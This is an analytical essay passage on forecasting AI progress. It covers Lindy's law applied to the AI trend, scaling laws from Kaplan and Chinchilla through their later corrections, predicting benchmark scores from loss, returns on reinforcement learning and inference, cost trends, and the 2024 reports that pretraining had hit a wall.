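Lindy's law, which Alexander recommends as a default, follows from one assumption: that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose it has lasted *a* years so far and will last *L* in total. The fraction already over, a ÷ L, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the trend to survive another *t* years, *L* must be more than a + t, so the fraction already over must be less than a ÷ (a + t). The chance of that is simply a ÷ (a + t), and the chance that the trend ends within *t* years is

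t ÷ (a + t).

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is 2 ÷ (7 + 2), or 22%, and the chance that it ends within seven years is 50%.

The median time left is therefore seven years. The average is infinite, because the rule allows a small chance of enormously long trends, which dominate the average. The law is usually worded to say that the average time left equals the trend's age. That requires a different distribution, in which the chance of surviving *t* more years is the square of the one above. The chance that the trend ends within two years then rises to 1 − (7 ÷ 9)², or 40%, and the median time left falls to 2.9 years. We have no AI-specific evidence for choosing between the two versions.

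The starting date matters at least as much.

| Trend dated from | Age (years) | Chance it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 | 13% |
| Alexander's choice, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| OpenAI's first reasoning model, September 2024 | 2 | 50% |
| Faster progress at Anthropic, October 2025 | 1 | 67% |

The four rows are not all answers to the same question. The last row is about how long the recent acceleration will last, and that acceleration could end with a return to the older trend. But a forecaster can still get the probability they want by choosing which trend to talk about. "Ends" means only that the trend changes shape, so the 22% is the chance of any such change, including a speed-up, not just a plateau.

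The assumption that we are looking at a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people argue about whether it will last when it has become important or when something seems to be going wrong with it.

### When the causes are known

Lindy's law is meant for cases where forecasters know nothing about the process behind a trend, but they do know something about AI. Developers have multiplied their spending and computing year after year, and forecasters can ask how much longer they will be able to. If a trend needs spending to triple every year, seven more years of it require about 2,200 times as much money. Lindy's law gives that even odds without taking into account whether anyone would fund it. Alexander accepts that understanding the process is better when it's possible, and thinks a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted the end of the trend in airspeed records.

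The cost data don't show what happens if spending slows. Under Wright's law, progress depends on how much people produce. If production grows by 20% a year and costs fall by 10%, slowing production growth to 10% should slow the fall in costs to about 5%. Under Moore's law, costs would keep falling by 10% a year. But Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so the two laws gave nearly the same forecasts. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that their forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

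AI's inputs and its measured abilities have risen together, so here too it is hard to tell whether progress depends on the inputs or just on time. If AI follows something like Wright's law, halving the growth rate of those inputs would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to fourteen months, which would be a severe slowdown but not a plateau.

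## Training experiments on scaling laws

Experiments can separate the effect of AI's inputs from the effect of time, because the researchers choose the inputs. They train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each model's pretraining loss and fit a formula to the results. They use this formula, called a scaling law, to predict the loss of a larger model, and may then train that model to check the prediction.

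A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of text, so training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP.

### From the first laws to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Kaplan, now at Anthropic, was then at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI. They found that loss followed a power law, so multiplying an input by a fixed factor cut the loss by a fixed percentage. Doubling the parameters cut it by about 5%, provided there was enough text, and ten times as much computing cut it by about 11%. The trend held as computing increased about 100-million-fold, with no sign of levelling off. Kaplan and colleagues noted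 that it would have to flatten before loss reached zero, but their formula had no term for this.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and concluded that size and text should instead grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. The earlier experiments had used the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how large training's adjustments are at each stage, for long and short runs. This made the short runs perform worse than they could have and skewed the estimated trade-off between size and text.

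Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula that is still in wide use:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

*E* is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Increasing only the model's size or only the amount of text shrinks just one of these two terms, so it soon stops helping much.

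In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the 2022 paper's results from the colours of the dots in a chart, fitted the formula again, and found that the paper's constants were wrong.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

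The original fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. The paper had also rounded β down to 0.28, which by itself inflates the text penalty by about 13%. The reported uncertainty range was a sign of trouble, because a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about as much computing as DeepMind had used for the earlier Gopher model. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. The corrected formula gives the first two rows below. The third row is a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and text, and therefore a hundred times its computing.

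| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Hypothetical | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

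Estimates of a loss curve's floor are as fragile as estimates of a sigmoid's ceiling. The original and corrected constants describe largely the same experiments, but they put the floor at 1.69 and 1.82 respectively. Chinchilla's removable loss was 0.23 under the original constants and 0.16 under the corrected ones.

### How far loss predictions have held

Hoffmann's formula describes existing experiments better than it predicts much larger ones. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted it to small training runs and tested it on larger ones. It predicted well up to about 20 times the computing of the largest run used for fitting, but was much worse by 100 times. Their own formula, which also accounts for how much text a model processes between adjustments, still predicted well at more than 1,000 times. Their largest models had only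 2 billion parameters.

Predictions can reach further when a team follows one carefully tuned recipe. Marin, a project that develops AI models in the open, published a forecast before training a model with 25 billion parameters. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss, although the training run used 300 times as much computing as the runs behind the forecast. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes another advance forecast, a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters. The finished model had a lower loss than predicted. Publishing a forecast before training prevents researchers from trying several formulas afterward and reporting the one that happened to work.

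The largest test so far involves MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Universal scaling law* (2026) predicted its final loss to within 0.3%, extrapolating about 130 times beyond the smaller models in the fit. The forecast didn't rely on smaller models alone, since the fit also used three early measurements from MAI-Base-2's own training. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies the method outside language and reports errors below 0.7% for five particle-physics models, at up to 113 times the computing used for fitting.

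These errors matter more than their size suggests, because most of the loss is irreducible. On the corrected Hoffmann curve, cutting Chinchilla's loss by 1% would take about twice the compute, and cutting it by 0.3% would take about 25% more. A forecast that misses by 0.3% is still very good, but a 5% error would make it almost useless.

Errors of that size do occur when text runs short and developers have to reuse it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a formula to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, including runs that repeated the same text many times. The formula's typical error was about 8% on models up to 20 times larger, compared with about 5% on the models used to fit it. The paper presents this as a clean transfer, but the formula is at best a rough guide to how much a shortage of text will slow progress.

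Two estimates of the slope agree encouragingly well. If a developer divides computing well between model size and training text, Hoffmann's formula becomes a power law in computing with an exponent of αβ ÷ (α + β), which is 0.178 with the corrected constants. *Universal scaling law* reports an exponent of 0.177 for Microsoft's law for its own models. In both cases, ten times as much computing removes about a third of the loss above the floor. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the designs and the text were different, but it doesn't suggest that the curve has started to bend.

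### What experimenters hold fixed

A scaling law applies to a particular recipe: a model design, a mixture of text, a way of cutting text into tokens and a set of training methods. It predicts how much more computing will improve models built with that recipe. Developers change every part of the recipe between generations, so next year's will have a different curve. A forecast of AI progress therefore also needs an estimate of how fast recipes improve, which a scaling law doesn't supply.

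Small experiments can mislead even when they use a single recipe. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for scaling laws in models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how thoroughly they tuned settings such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, they found no scaling law. With 64 they found a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. About 8% of combinations came close to the best possible loss at the smallest size, compared with 28% for models of 134 million parameters. Someone who tunes too little may therefore conclude that a method doesn't scale when the problem is poorly chosen settings.

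The estimate of irreducible loss, the floor of the curve, was again the weak point. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate samples of their runs, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimated floors varied widely. In one test they compared two designs that differ in where the model rescales its internal values. One design was better at every size they tried. It stayed ahead in the fitted curves if the two designs shared a floor, but the other design eventually overtook it if each had its own. They could not tell from the experiment which assumption was right.

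### Why loss follows a power law

One family of theories treats training as a problem in linear regression. Suppose that text contains an endless list of patterns, and that missing the *n*th most important one costs a model P ÷ n^p in loss. A model with *N* parameters learns the *N* most important patterns. The ones it misses then cost it, in total, about

P ÷ ((p − 1) × N^(p − 1)),

which is a power law in the model's size. A *p* of about 1.35 gives the exponent in the corrected Hoffmann formula. As Li and Maddison explain, the penalty for limited text has a similar origin. Training picks up the important patterns first, and the rest take more and more data.

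A related theory replaces the patterns with separate skills, a few useful in almost every sentence and most rarely needed. Another theory compares learning to mapping a surface. The more directions in which the surface can vary, the more points it takes to halve the error, so the exponent depends on how complicated the data are.

None of these theories predicts where the power law stops. They explain the power law in loss by assuming that the importance of patterns also follows a power law and that the list of patterns is infinite. If importance fell faster beyond some point, the loss curve would bend there, but the theories don't show how to find that point in advance. They also take the irreducible loss as given. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. The main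 reason to expect the curve to continue is the record of successful predictions.

### From loss to ability

Predicting a future model's loss isn't enough to predict what the model will be able to do. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified where predictability is lost. They studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and checked how closely the result on each question tracked training compute.

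One measure of performance on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write. For about 90% of questions, the correlation between this measure and the amount of computing was above 0.75. The share fell to about 40% when the right answer was compared only with the other options offered. Scoring each question as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

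To predict a model's score, a forecaster would need to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers change as well as that of the right one, and average loss doesn't include this information. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1.5%, with the rest spread over other things it might write. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The right answer's probability has doubled, which lowers the loss, but the larger model gets the question wrong because it gives the wrong answer a higher probability.

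Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the results of an earlier study with 46 tasks and found that scores followed a simple, smooth relationship with loss on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets seemed better. Small differences in set-up also mattered. Scores on one test of common sense rose smoothly in one study but changed direction in another that offered fewer answer choices.

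Five months later, a team at Apple reported much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss and predicted accuracy directly from computing. Their formula is

−ln Q = A ÷ C^α,

where *Q* is accuracy, adjusted so that guessing scores zero, and *C* is training computing. Say that a model scores 50% and α is 0.2, a value chosen for illustration. Ten times the computing then gives 65%, and a hundred times gives 76%. Over a wider range the formula traces an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%.

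Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula on the smaller runs and predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing. The average error was 2 percentage points, ranging from half a point on science questions to 5.6 points on school mathematics problems. Predicting loss first and then using it to predict scores was less accurate, because errors from the two steps compounded.

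### Why the studies disagree

The Apple team made reasonable choices that simplified its task. It used one consistent recipe, kept the ratio of text to parameters fixed in its main tests, fitted curves only to scores at least 5 points better than guessing, and extrapolated less than tenfold. The 46 tasks included many on which small models were still guessing or close to it, and there is no trend to fit until scores start to rise. On some of the tasks counted as failures, models improved sharply but not along the expected curve. So the two results are compatible. Scores are fairly predictable over short distances once they have started to rise, and hard to predict before that.

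Averaging over tasks makes forecasts more accurate too. The researchers who first ran the 46 tasks also forecast the average error over a set of tasks for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and came within one percentage point using a twentieth of the computing used to train that model. Odd behaviour on one task tends to cancel out odd behaviour on another, so an index of many benchmarks should be easier to extrapolate than any single test in it.

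The shape of the curve is uncertain even in the Apple data. Krajewski and colleagues compared their formula with a more flexible one that allows a bend, and each had the smaller error on six of the twelve benchmarks. Their main formula also assumes that every score would reach 100% with enough computing power, so a good fit is not evidence against scores levelling off below 100%.

Work published in 2026 has clarified when loss is a good guide to test scores. Lourie and colleagues found that models trained on the same text and with equal loss had similar scores, even when their designs differed. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found the same for models that had reused text or trained on paraphrases of it. Loss is a much poorer guide when models have different training histories. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues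 ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text. The correlation with the models' true ranking on hard tests of mathematics, science and programming was only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order.

Patel and colleagues did better by giving each model worked solutions and measuring how well it predicted each token. A combination of such measures reached a correlation of 0.81 on tests that weren't used to choose it. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right step, so this method can detect progress while the ordinary score is stuck at zero. However, a person or a stronger model has to write the solutions first.

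Other researchers have stopped looking for a single formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the histories of many public models and used it to predict how accuracy would change on 66 tasks. Its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-curves fitted to loss. Such predictions are useful to a developer halfway through a training run, but the network was trained on existing kinds of models, so it may not detect a break caused by a new training method.

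Such breaks are common because developers keep training a model after pretraining ends. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training can shift scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, have similar losses but very different abilities. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence of a plateau in ability, and a falling one doesn't guarantee that any particular skill will improve.

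### Better text or better recipes

In an experiment published in September 2026, two researchers varied the training recipe and the text, which a scaling law holds fixed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from the one for OpenAI's GPT-2 to the one for OLMo 2, an open model. The text ranged from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had recommended to much larger collections that software had filtered for quality. The researchers trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different text, so they used scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

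At the largest budget, changing from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much computing, and changing the recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. Adding one effect for the text and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the researchers concluded that the gains were mostly independent. The gains were less independent when measured in computing. Making both changes was equivalent to using 1.57 times as much computing per year, or about 15 times over the six years, whereas independent gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would multiply to about 44.

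The experiment's small scale limits how well its results apply to leading models. Its largest runs used a ten-thousandth of the computing in Marin's largest. Many recipe improvements keep very large runs stable or make them affordable, and these do little for a tiny model. Filtering probably matters more for small models, which have no spare capacity for low-quality data. The researchers also tuned mainly the learning rate, and small models are very sensitive to their settings, so the figure for recipes is less certain than its error bars imply. An outside estimate for pretraining as a whole is about threefold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 64.

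If better text has contributed more than better recipes, past progress is a less reliable guide to the future. Most of the collections are different selections from the same crawl of the web, and selecting more carefully from it can yield only limited gains. Developers can also generate text with AI or pay experts to write it, but the experiment didn't test either approach.

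## Diminishing returns on computing and money

Even if a scaling law holds exactly, the returns on spending can be very poor. Under the law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where *C* is the computing used in training. Doubling *C* multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a cut of 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 doublings, or 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much computing.

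If the first training run cost $1 million, a run with half the loss would cost about $1 trillion at the same prices, because it would take about 20 doublings of computing. Each doubling cuts the loss by 3.4%, but the first adds $1 million to the cost and the twentieth adds $524 billion.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, emphasizes this calculation in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much computing as the model before, and that in most of life we would expect 70 times the resources to bring a visible improvement. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given loss, but in Ord's view they do not improve the exponent relating computing to loss. Developers have already halved the loss once, using a million times as much computing. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that "probably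 it's game over" after one more halving.

The estimate that halving loss takes a million times the computing comes from a formula in which loss can fall toward zero. The corrected Hoffmann formula instead includes a minimum loss that more computing can't remove. Under that formula, no amount of computing could halve Chinchilla's total loss, but halving the part above the minimum would take about 49 times the computing (2^(1 ÷ 0.178)).

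Neither figure measures how useful the improvement is. By the 2020 law, 70 times as much computing cuts loss by just 19%, yet anyone who used both GPT-3 and GPT-4 could tell them apart. Ord accepts this, and thinks the value of AI may grow much faster than the technical measures do and that this is why companies keep paying.

### Steady progress from exponential spending

Diminishing returns don't slow progress if the inputs grow fast enough. When computing grows by a factor *g* every year, the 2020 law gives the same percentage fall in loss every year, 1 − *g*^(−0.05). Ord cites estimates from Epoch AI that computing was growing fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. Together these are equivalent to a twelvefold yearly increase in computing.

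| Growth in computing per year | Gain from algorithms per year | Fall in loss per year | Years to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 11.7% | 5.6 |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 8.6% | 7.7 |
| None | 3-fold | 5.3% | 12.6 |
| None | None | None | Never |

Slower growth in computing slows progress, but only the last row shows a plateau. The third row is probably too optimistic, because researchers need computing to find and test better algorithms.

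Developers' spending on computing has grown about as fast as this arithmetic requires. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Meanwhile, the best score on the ECI has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI.

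If both trends continue, each 14-point gain will cost about four times as much as the one before. The comparison is rough because much of the money goes to serving customers rather than raising scores. But if scores depended only on spending, and spending could at most double each year, the next 14 points would take two years instead of one.

### Ord on reinforcement learning and inference

Developers can also put computing into reinforcement learning or into inference scaling, which lets the finished model compute for longer on each answer. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart for each method showing accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students.

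Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares how accuracy rises with inference compute and with reinforcement learning compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises accuracy roughly half as much, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. A later OpenAI chart is consistent with this, showing accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

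Ord then estimates, more roughly, that using reinforcement learning to match the jump from one GPT model to the next would take a millionfold increase in compute. Up to GPT-4, each jump took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Other researchers had estimated that matching such a jump through inference takes a 1,000-fold increase, and reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten, or six instead of three.

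Scaling up reinforcement learning was nonetheless cheap at first, because developers had used so little of it. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, using ten times as much raises the total cost by only 9%. Scaling it up becomes expensive once it uses as much computing as pretraining, as an xAI chart suggested it did for the company's Grok 4 model in July 2025. The next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost by (1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.5.

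In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, Ord expected one more tenfold increase in RL scale before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In the November version, he allowed for a tenfold or hundredfold increase. After that, he argued, developers would have to rely on inference. They pay for training once, but they pay for inference every time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord estimated his slopes from a few data points. Those points also come from a period when OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning, because it was such a small part of total costs. Better methods may have steepened the slope since then. In one published comparison, performance improved more than twice as fast with added computing under the best method as under a common alternative, though at a much smaller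 scale than o1 or o3.

Ord's slopes may be right for o1 and o3, but later evidence counts against his conclusion that inference was the only remaining source of gains. He assumed that gains from pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has since begun to fall faster, and METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic to the month he first published.

His point about inference costs needs a distinction made in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Suppose a model does a one-hour task for $6 and a person would charge $60. If the next model does a two-hour task for $12, it still costs a tenth of what the person would charge, now $120, and developers could repeat that gain many times. If it needs $60 for the two-hour task, its cost has risen from 10% to 50% of the person's, and another increase like that would make it more expensive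 than the person.

Only the second case is a worrying form of inference scaling. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 falls under the first case, but it illustrates the argument with invented data. A reader suggested checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the models' time horizon.

An AI's answer could be worth buying even if it costs more than a person's labour. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility that a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query can't. Ord's objection is stronger for everyday work, where a person can usually provide the answer for less.

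### Reinforcement learning curves with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured such curves directly, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They ran most of their experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained on mathematics problems and tested on 1,000 problems held out from training. They fitted its pass rate *R* with an S-curve:

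R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B).

*C* is the computing spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the pass rate at the start and *A* is the ceiling. *M* is the computing needed for half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. In the team's final recipe, ScaleRL, *B* was about 2. A model trained that way gets about 80% of its possible gain at twice *M*, 90% at three times *M* and 99% at ten times *M*, so going from three to ten times *M* adds only about 9% of the possible gain.

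The ceiling rose when the researchers changed the training recipe. The software that generates a model's answers and the software that trains it calculate slightly different probabilities, which distorts the training. The researchers reduced this mismatch by computing the last layer more precisely, and the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeats of the final recipe gave a margin of error of about 0.02, so the increase was too large to be noise.

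Three other changes raised the ceiling: a different formula for turning rewards into adjustments, larger batches of problems, and letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000. A larger model surpassed the small one's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. Several other popular techniques mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time from ScaleRL, and most of the ceilings hardly changed. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model when the rest of the recipe was in place. A ceiling therefore depends on the whole recipe, the model and the set of problems. A developer whose training run flattens out has reached the limit for that combination, and the next recipe may do much better.

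ScaleRL's curve, fitted to the first 50,000 hours of its longest run, also closely matched the next 50,000, though that is only a doubling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a formula that has no ceiling, in which every tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of points. Both explained more than 99% of the variation on average. Their predictions were reliable in mathematics up to about twice the computing used for the fit, but less reliable in coding and planning.

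The S-curve flattens only late in training, at budgets that most researchers can't afford, so most of them can't tell which formula is right.

### Small gains over long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that scores on short tasks make progress look slower than it is. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes *n* steps with probability pⁿ. The length at which it has an even chance is

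n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long, even though the gain looks like saturation on a test of single steps. So a time horizon can double at regular intervals while accuracy per step rises by smaller and smaller amounts.

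Returns still diminish, because developers have to keep halving the error rate to keep doubling the task length, but they diminish much less severely than the loss figures suggest. If errors per step fell as slowly as loss does under the 2020 law, each doubling would take a million times the computing. With effective computing growing twelvefold a year and time horizons doubling every seven months, each doubling has instead taken roughly four times the effective computing.

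The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, equally likely at every step and never corrected by the model. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, reached the fifteenth turn without a mistake less than half the time.

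Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of wrong answers in the record of each model's earlier turns. The more mistakes this record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Larger models lost less accuracy when the record was long, but not when it was full of errors. So mistakes make further mistakes more likely in these models, and the formula overstates how far they will get through a task.

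Reasoning models were the exception. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same however many earlier answers were wrong. The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while several large models that had to answer without reasoning managed no more than six. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent, it made about one mistake every 10,000 steps.

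Real tasks are messier than adding up numbers and often let a model notice and fix a mistake, but the simple formula may still be roughly right. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) summarises Ord's earlier argument that AI agents fail at a constant rate for every minute a task would take a person. With a 50% horizon of one hour, this predicts an 80% horizon of 60 × ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 19 minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. This is close to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the errors are independent, because tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty.

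### A trillion dollars for 90%

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, December 2023), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated the diminishing returns on training spending. It used OpenAI's published curve for how well its models solved programming problems and assumed that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. On that curve, the pass rate was about 65% for a $10 million model and 75% for a $100 million model, and it would rise to about 80% for $1 billion and only about 90% for $1 trillion.

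Alongside the projection, Lohn reports that the record was already higher, since by November 2023 someone had adapted GPT-4 to score 94.4% on the programming test. On his curve, reaching that score by scaling alone would have cost more than a quadrillion dollars.

The two figures aren't quite comparable, because OpenAI's curve covers only 23 problems from one of the test's easier levels, but the gap between them is too large for that to matter much. Lohn estimated the cost of scaling up the same method, and he says himself that ingenuity was producing more progress than scale. "A trillion dollars for 90%" is therefore a bad forecast of AI's programming ability, although it's easy to quote as one.

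Lohn also thought that diminishing returns were already making developers reluctant to spend. A line with a kink fitted the computing used by the largest models much better than a straight line did, with a BIC gap of 32. The waits between GPT models had also doubled each time, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. Another doubling would have meant 2,000 days, but GPT-5 came after about 880. Growth in computing may well have slowed since the 2010s, as the kink suggests, but the rise in Anthropic's spending since 2023 is hard to reconcile with reluctance to spend.

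### The price of an old score and the price of a new record

The cost of matching a score that AI has already reached falls fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

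The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Epoch AI gave a rougher figure of 5- to 10-fold in its February reply to Ord. The reply also lists technical causes, such as training small models to imitate large ones and teaching models to reason more briefly.

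New records are getting more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025), as revised in March 2026, estimates that the price of running the leading models rises 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Suppose the best model costs $100 per task today, the price of a record triples each year and the price of matching an old score falls 13-fold. In a year, a new record would cost $300 per task, while matching today's best score would cost about $8.

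| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching today's record | $100 | $7.70 | $0.59 |
| Setting the newest record | $100 | $300 | $900 |

Ord's worry applies to the bottom row and Epoch AI's answer to the top one. Today's best ability will probably cost much less in a year, but a company that wants to stay in front has to pay more every time. The bottom row is more useful for detecting a plateau, because prices for old scores could keep falling for years after records had stopped, as developers found cheaper ways to do the same things.

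The 13-fold figure may also overstate the technology's progress. Small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on benchmarks, but Epoch AI finds them more brittle elsewhere. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article asked how much of the fall in price comes from AI companies selling at a loss. Another expected the price of finished work to fall far more slowly, because it includes failed attempts and the time of the person who checks the result.

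## The pretraining records published by OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the leading AI developers were seeing diminishing returns. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, according to employees who had tried it. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. Commentators described this as AI "hitting a wall", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that "there is no wall".

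Neither side published a measurement. The reports relied on employees' impressions and on Sutskever, who knew the field as well as anyone but whose new company was betting on a different approach.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Altman warned that it was a giant, expensive model that wouldn't "crush benchmarks", and OpenAI charged 30 times as much for input text as it did with GPT-4o. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, had early access. He estimated that its pretraining used about ten times as much computing as GPT-4's, and he thought everything was a little better. He then posted five pairs of unlabelled answers from the two models, and most voters preferred GPT-4's answer in four of them. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API that July.

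A "wall" could have meant that bigger training runs no longer lowered loss as the scaling laws predict, that they did lower it but users hardly noticed, or that OpenAI had run them badly. Outsiders needed the loss figures to tell which of these was true, but the companies kept the figures secret for another two years.

### Thirteen models on the same code

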